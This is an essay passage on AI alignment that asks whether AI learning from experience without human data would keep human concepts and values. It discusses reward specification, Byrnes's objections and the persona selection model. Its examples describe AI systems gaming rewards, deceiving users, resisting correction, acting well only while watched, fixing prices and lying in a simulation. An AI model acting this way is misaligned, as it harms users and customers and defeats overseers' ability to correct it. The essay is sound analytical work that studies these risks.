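In human languages, common words tend to be short, which saves effort. English speakers say "the" far more often than "nevertheless", for example. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether neural networks would develop this pattern by themselves. One network saw an item and sent a string of symbols, and another had to identify the item from the string. Some items came up much more often than others, and the networks were rewarded only when the item was identified correctly.

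The networks learned to communicate, but they gave the most common items the longest messages. Suppose three items make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of the conversation. If their messages are one, two and three symbols long, respectively, the average length is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 symbols. Reversing the lengths raises the average to 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. A human speaker would find the second code tiresome, but the networks earn the same reward with either code if the listener always identifies the item. Longer messages were also easier for the listening network to tell apart.

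When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised long messages, common items began to get shorter messages. In *LazImpa*, Mathieu Rita, Chaabouni and Emmanuel Dupoux (2020) gradually increased the speaker's penalty for long messages and trained the listener to identify the item as early as possible. The networks came close to the most efficient code, but only when the researchers changed both speaker and listener. The researchers imposed the pressure to be brief, but they did not need to show the networks any human language.

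### What pushes learners together or apart

These results are compatible with the evidence for convergence. Learners that face the same world and the same demanding tasks have fewer good solutions available, so they tend to make similar distinctions. Learners with different senses, constraints and goals have reasons to make different distinctions. The communicating networks shared a task with human speakers, but talking took them no effort. Image classifiers share the category "cat" with people, but they can detect faint patterns that human eyes miss, and their training did not penalise them for relying on those patterns.

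This weakens the divergence premise, because the absence of human data is neither necessary nor sufficient for foreign concepts. Classifiers trained on human photographs and labels still developed strange habits, while AlphaZero trained without human games and rediscovered much of human chess. Changing a machine's sensors or goals might do more to give it unfamiliar concepts than removing human examples would. Adding the pressures that people face, as Rita and colleagues did, could make its concepts more familiar.

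Existing methods could still miss a concept that people don't have. Searching a network for known concepts, such as king safety or redshift, can find only those concepts. Comparing neighbours, the items a network represents as similar, requires no list of human concepts, but a low score doesn't show whether the difference comes from an unknown concept, missing information or noise. An investigator would have to find out what a network uses to separate items that people group together, then test whether that distinction predicts anything.

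A fair test of convergence would also need learners whose training does not reflect the same human choices. Models trained on web photographs, captions or the same simulations may agree because people selected or produced the data. AstroPTv2 and Specformer are more independent, since one learned from images of galaxies and the other from spectra, but the main results pool this pair with models trained on everyday photographs. Researchers could instead train one network only on radar measurements of a forest and another only on sound recordings from it, without human labels. They could then compare the networks with each other and with people who know the forest. They would need to repeat the training several times, because chance alone led AlphaZero to different chess openings in different runs.

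The Platonic hypothesis could still be true if both networks agreed with each other but not with the people. Learners that converge on reality will converge on human concepts only where those concepts fit reality. A machine that learned anatomy from scans of adult skulls should agree with Vesalius, against Galen, that the lower jaw is a single bone.

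## Whether human values would be lost along with human biases

Scans of adult skulls can correct Galen's mistake about the jaw, but they can't show that a surgeon ought to spare a patient pain. A machine that learned medicine without human data might avoid the mistake but also lack the concern for patients. The improvement premise matters most for AI alignment here, because a system could outperform humans at every task that has an outside check and still not care what happens to people.

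### Why experience corrects beliefs but not goals

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing. If the detective then writes down butter, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record, which ought to change when it doesn't match the world, while a goal is like the list, which doesn't have to change when the world doesn't match it.

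Learning programs treat beliefs and goals differently in the same way. A simple rule for correcting a prediction is:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (outcome − old prediction)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If a program predicts 10°C, the thermometer shows 14°C and α is 0.25, the next prediction is 11°C. To choose an action, a program can add up the rewards R of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability P, and take the action with the highest total:

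expected reward = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × R(outcome)

Experience improves the program's estimates of P but cannot show that R is wrong, because the program uses R to judge every outcome. If DeepMind had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, AlphaZero would have become skilled at getting itself checkmated, and none of its games would have revealed an error.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, gives the example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) of an observer who sees Ahmed join a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to the human brain's innate rewards for fitting in and following norms.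 A machine without such rewards could learn everything about what people value without sharing any of those values.

Experience can correct many intermediate goals, because they rest on beliefs about how to achieve something else. A doctor who bleeds patients to cure them will stop on learning that bleeding makes them worse, but only because the doctor already wants them to recover.

### Would cooperation be enough?

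Agents that interact repeatedly might develop norms without human examples, as the self-taught drivers did when they settled on a side of the road. Sutton hopes for something like this. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he advocates "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

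Game theory supports part of this hope. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim nothing, and if both cheat, each gains 1. After every deal there is a 90 percent chance of another, so they make ten deals on average. A trader who stays honest with an honest partner gains an average of 30 in total. One who always cheats gains 5 from the first deal, but the partner then cheats too, so the remaining deals add only 9 on average, for a total of 14. Honesty is therefore more profitable, even for a trader who cares nothing for the other.

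This depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. If the partner is too weak to refuse a deal or to cheat in return, the cheater gains 5 every time, for a total of 50. Byrnes compares this with the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans would have gained from trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Working-age people today could likewise take everything their elderly parents own, but most don't because they care about their parents.

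Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices, and it lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The price-fixing agreement was a working norm among the sellers, but it would have made customers pay more.

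A better version of the objection appeals to evolution. Natural selection gave people sympathy and a dislike of unfairness without any teacher, so a similar process might do the same for machines. That may be possible, but evolution did it by changing what people find rewarding, over many generations in which they depended on their relatives and neighbours. Self-play with a fixed reward doesn't change what the machine is rewarded for. Even if machines evolved sympathy for each other, it might not extend to people.

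### Could a machine discover moral truths?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a system able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also work out that cruelty is wrong. Mathematicians in different cultures have reached the same theorems even though numbers can't be observed, and realists suggest that careful moral thinkers can also reach the same conclusions.

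In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that some desires are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, yet he seems to be making a mistake. If his indifference to his own pain is irrational, a machine's indifference to other people's pain might be irrational too.

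The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man may be irrational, but he could still be intelligent in this sense, since he could plan his Tuesdays skillfully. Even if moral truths exist, a machine might fail to discover them, or might discover them and not be motivated to act on them.

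A moral realist can answer that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out the ability in dispute, which is recognising good reasons for having a goal. But a machine without that ability could still be dangerous, because it could design weapons or deceive its operators. People on both sides also sometimes read too much into Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a particular training method is to produce a callous machine.

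The agreement among human moralists that realists point to is weak evidence about machines. Human moralists share social instincts and have read many of the same books, so they might agree even if there were no moral truths to find. Even a machine that did discover moral truths might not preserve what people value. It might conclude, for example, that human comfort does not justify what people do to farm animals.

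### Values that are themselves prejudices

It might be right for AI to leave some human values behind. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people were slaves by nature, and respectable opinion accepted slavery for most of recorded history. A machine that preserved the values of 1700 would have preserved that acceptance of slavery. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are best, and has asked who should have the authority to define an AI's goals.

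Evidence can remove some of these values. Aristotle claimed that natural slaves lacked the capacity to deliberate, which is a false claim about people's abilities. But many owners defended slavery because they profited from it, and they were right that it was profitable. A learner that corrects every false belief would discard Aristotle's argument but could keep the owners' goal of profiting from slavery.

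In September 2025 Sutton discussed the problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wanted AI to have "prosocial" values. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everybody can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is. Sutton replied that children always end up with values their parents find strange. He warned that people who insist on one future for the whole world will come into conflict, and proposed that change should be voluntary.

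His rule is attractive, but it gives an answer only after somebody has decided whose agreement counts. The people held in slavery had never agreed to it, and their owners did not agree to end it. Most people would now say that the enslaved had the better claim, but that is a moral judgement about equality, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker to confirm it. Patel's approach faces a similar difficulty, since parents also pass on their prejudices with a clear conscience.

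In practice, whoever writes the reward decides which human values the system keeps. A developer who trains a system to maximise sales has already settled many questions about whose interests matter, perhaps without noticing.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards

Silver and Sutton would give much of this decision to the user. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, rather than experts' advance judgements. These could include heart rate, exam results, profit, energy consumption or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People's reports can also count. If someone eats a cake and says it was tasty, that is better evidence about the recipe than the opinion of an expert who has only read it.

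A system that pursues a single measurement would be hard to direct towards whatever a user wants, so one proposal is to add a second neural network that learns the reward function. This network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines the available measurements into one number. The agent learns to maximise that number, while the user's feedback gradually changes how the network calculates it.

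Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and the reward starts as one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep earns 15 points. The assistant finds that it can earn 19 by persuading her to walk 14,000 steps and sleep for five hours. She complains that she is exhausted, so the network reduces the reward for a thousand steps to a quarter of a point. The moderate day now earns 9 points and the exhausting one 8.5, so the assistant recommends the moderate day instead.

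Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit. They argue that an agent told to make paperclips, Bostrom's famous example of a badly chosen goal, could respond to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set each other targets and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole. They also acknowledge that experiential learning increases some risks and that their method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

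This proposal deliberately keeps the agent dependent on people for its values, so the independence premise does not hold for them. The agent could find its own methods, but people would have to keep supplying the standard it uses to judge those methods.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but argues that this proposal would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die. One of his reasons is specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

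The fitness assistant could do something similar by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter registered 100,000 steps while she slept for seven hours, the assistant would earn 32 points even after the correction. She could complain again, but a more capable agent might earn more by deceiving her or forcing her to give good feedback. Byrnes compares the choice between possible reward functions to a "snake pit", because a flexible way of choosing doesn't help if every option is dangerous.

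Agents can also acquire goals that differ from their reward. Many reinforcement learning agents plan with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate may be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding, because she has learned to value other things. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. Such choices are admirable in a person, but a designer would worry about an agent that edited its own reward function to protect a goal nobody had intended.

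Developers deal with such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make money, until an agent can plan well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle. It might then behave well only while its developers are watching. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says the problem is harder for reinforcement learning agents than for today's chatbots because developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

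Shorter-term goals might make an agent safer. An assistant rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize power, but it also wouldn't do the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton count it as a benefit when an AI finds effective long-term strategies that people don't understand, while some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind regard this as a danger to avoid.

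Byrnes makes a stronger case that the proposal is incomplete than that it would end in disaster. Specification gaming is common, and an adjustable reward helps only while the user can notice and correct problems. He also predicts that an agent of this kind that seemed friendly would almost certainly be pretending, but this assumes that no partial success in training would carry over to more capable systems, which nobody has been able to test. He thinks a solution probably exists, since people can be both clever and kind, but says nobody yet knows how to write the reward function.

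### Answers to Byrnes

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and he has rejected such fears more generally. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that at a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 he called fear of AI "exaggerated" and said that organisations and people who benefit from that fear stir it up. This may be true of some, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In the talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton also objected that people are judging AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton do the same when they predict what such systems will achieve.

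A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that specification gaming makes a system less useful as well as less safe. An AI that does research and games its reward will write impressive papers whose methods don't work. Companies might therefore have to solve the problem before they could build anything dangerously capable.

Byrnes thinks companies could work around this problem without solving it. A company could give its customer a reward button to press only after confirming that the work had succeeded, for example once a billion dollars had reached the customer's bank account and passed an audit. The agent would stay useful until it could seize the button. Byrnes argues that this would not work for alignment research, because people can't reliably tell a correct solution from a persuasive wrong one.

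The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would lose most of the benefit of automation, and that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the behaviour people want from a machine is as easy to check as its profits. Mathematical proofs are that easy to check, but honesty is much harder, because a lie looks the same as the truth to anyone who believes it.

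### Human character in today's models

Language models have so far kept much of the character they learned from human text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain this with what they call the persona selection model. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, who answers the user.

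This account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to take on a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it no longer implied bad intentions.

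Models also behave like characters from their training text in ways that probably nobody rewarded. Claude has used the phrase "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a cliché in writing about dangerous AI.

Measurements inside the models are a third kind of evidence. After GPT-4o was trained on bad examples, researchers found a pattern of activity that controlled much of its harmful behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. In another study, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that familiar patterns may be easier to find, which would make the models look more human than they are.

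One experiment fits the account less well. The researchers wrote a user's message that proposed tossing a coin and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it preferred if the coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, the base model typically treated heads and tails as about equally likely. The preference affected even text written as the user, so post-training had done more than choose a character for the Assistant's lines.

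If the account is broadly right, these models learned both their decency and their prejudices from human text, and they also learned from it to play characters who fix prices. Developers can select among the characters, but only from those found in human text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far this will hold under much heavier reinforcement learning. They note that training can produce goals without any human character to draw on, as it did in programs such as AlphaZero. Larger post-training runs would give more opportunity for this, particularly if they involved tasks far from human experience, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. But reusing an existing character may remain the easiest way for a model to earn its rewards. The researchers did not find their account becoming less useful as post-training grew substantially in 2025, though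 they describe this as an intuition.

Byrnes accepts that imitation keeps today's models humane, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) he argues that it also keeps them from going far beyond human knowledge. He imagines millions of models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to favour ideas that achieve goals. The influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

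A commenter replied that people also invent things by pursuing goals, but their social instincts restrain them as they do. A model that had learned both the pursuit of goals and the restraint from human text might keep both. The driving experiments suggest that this is possible. Agents kept human manners through billions of steps of self-play because the designers kept penalising departures from those manners, but the polite agents took longer to arrive.

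### Three hiring models

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. A tool trained on results instead of past decisions might avoid this kind of prejudice, but past decisions can also contain values worth keeping.

Suppose a company gives applicants a test with a maximum score of 10, and each extra point means £5,000 more work a year. Its managers have always taken a point off applicants from one district, because they wrongly believe that people there are unreliable. But they have never counted it against a wheelchair user that the office would need a £3,000 ramp, because they think that would be unfair. One applicant from the district scores 7, a wheelchair user from elsewhere also scores 7, and a third applicant, to whom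 neither consideration applies, scores 6.5. Three models rate them for a one-year job:

| Model | From the district | Wheelchair user | Third applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates past decisions | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Rewarded for employees' output | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Rewarded for profit | 7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The model that imitates the managers inherits both their prejudice and their fairness. The model rewarded for employees' output drops the prejudice if it hires enough people from the district to learn that they work as well as their scores predict. But if the managers also rated that output and marked down people from the district, the prejudice would be part of the reward, and the model would keep it.

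The model rewarded for profit also loses the prejudice, but it ranks the wheelchair user last. The ramp would lower its reward by 0.6 of a point, as it predicts, so more experience would only confirm the rating. The model rewarded for output has no concept of fairness, but it treats her fairly because a person decided to leave the cost of the ramp out of its reward.

Feedback of the kind Silver and Sutton propose might correct the profit model, but the user giving it would be the company rather than the applicant it turned away. If her complaints did reduce the reward, the model could avoid them by recommending the ramp, or more cheaply by advertising the next job where wheelchair users would be unlikely to see it.
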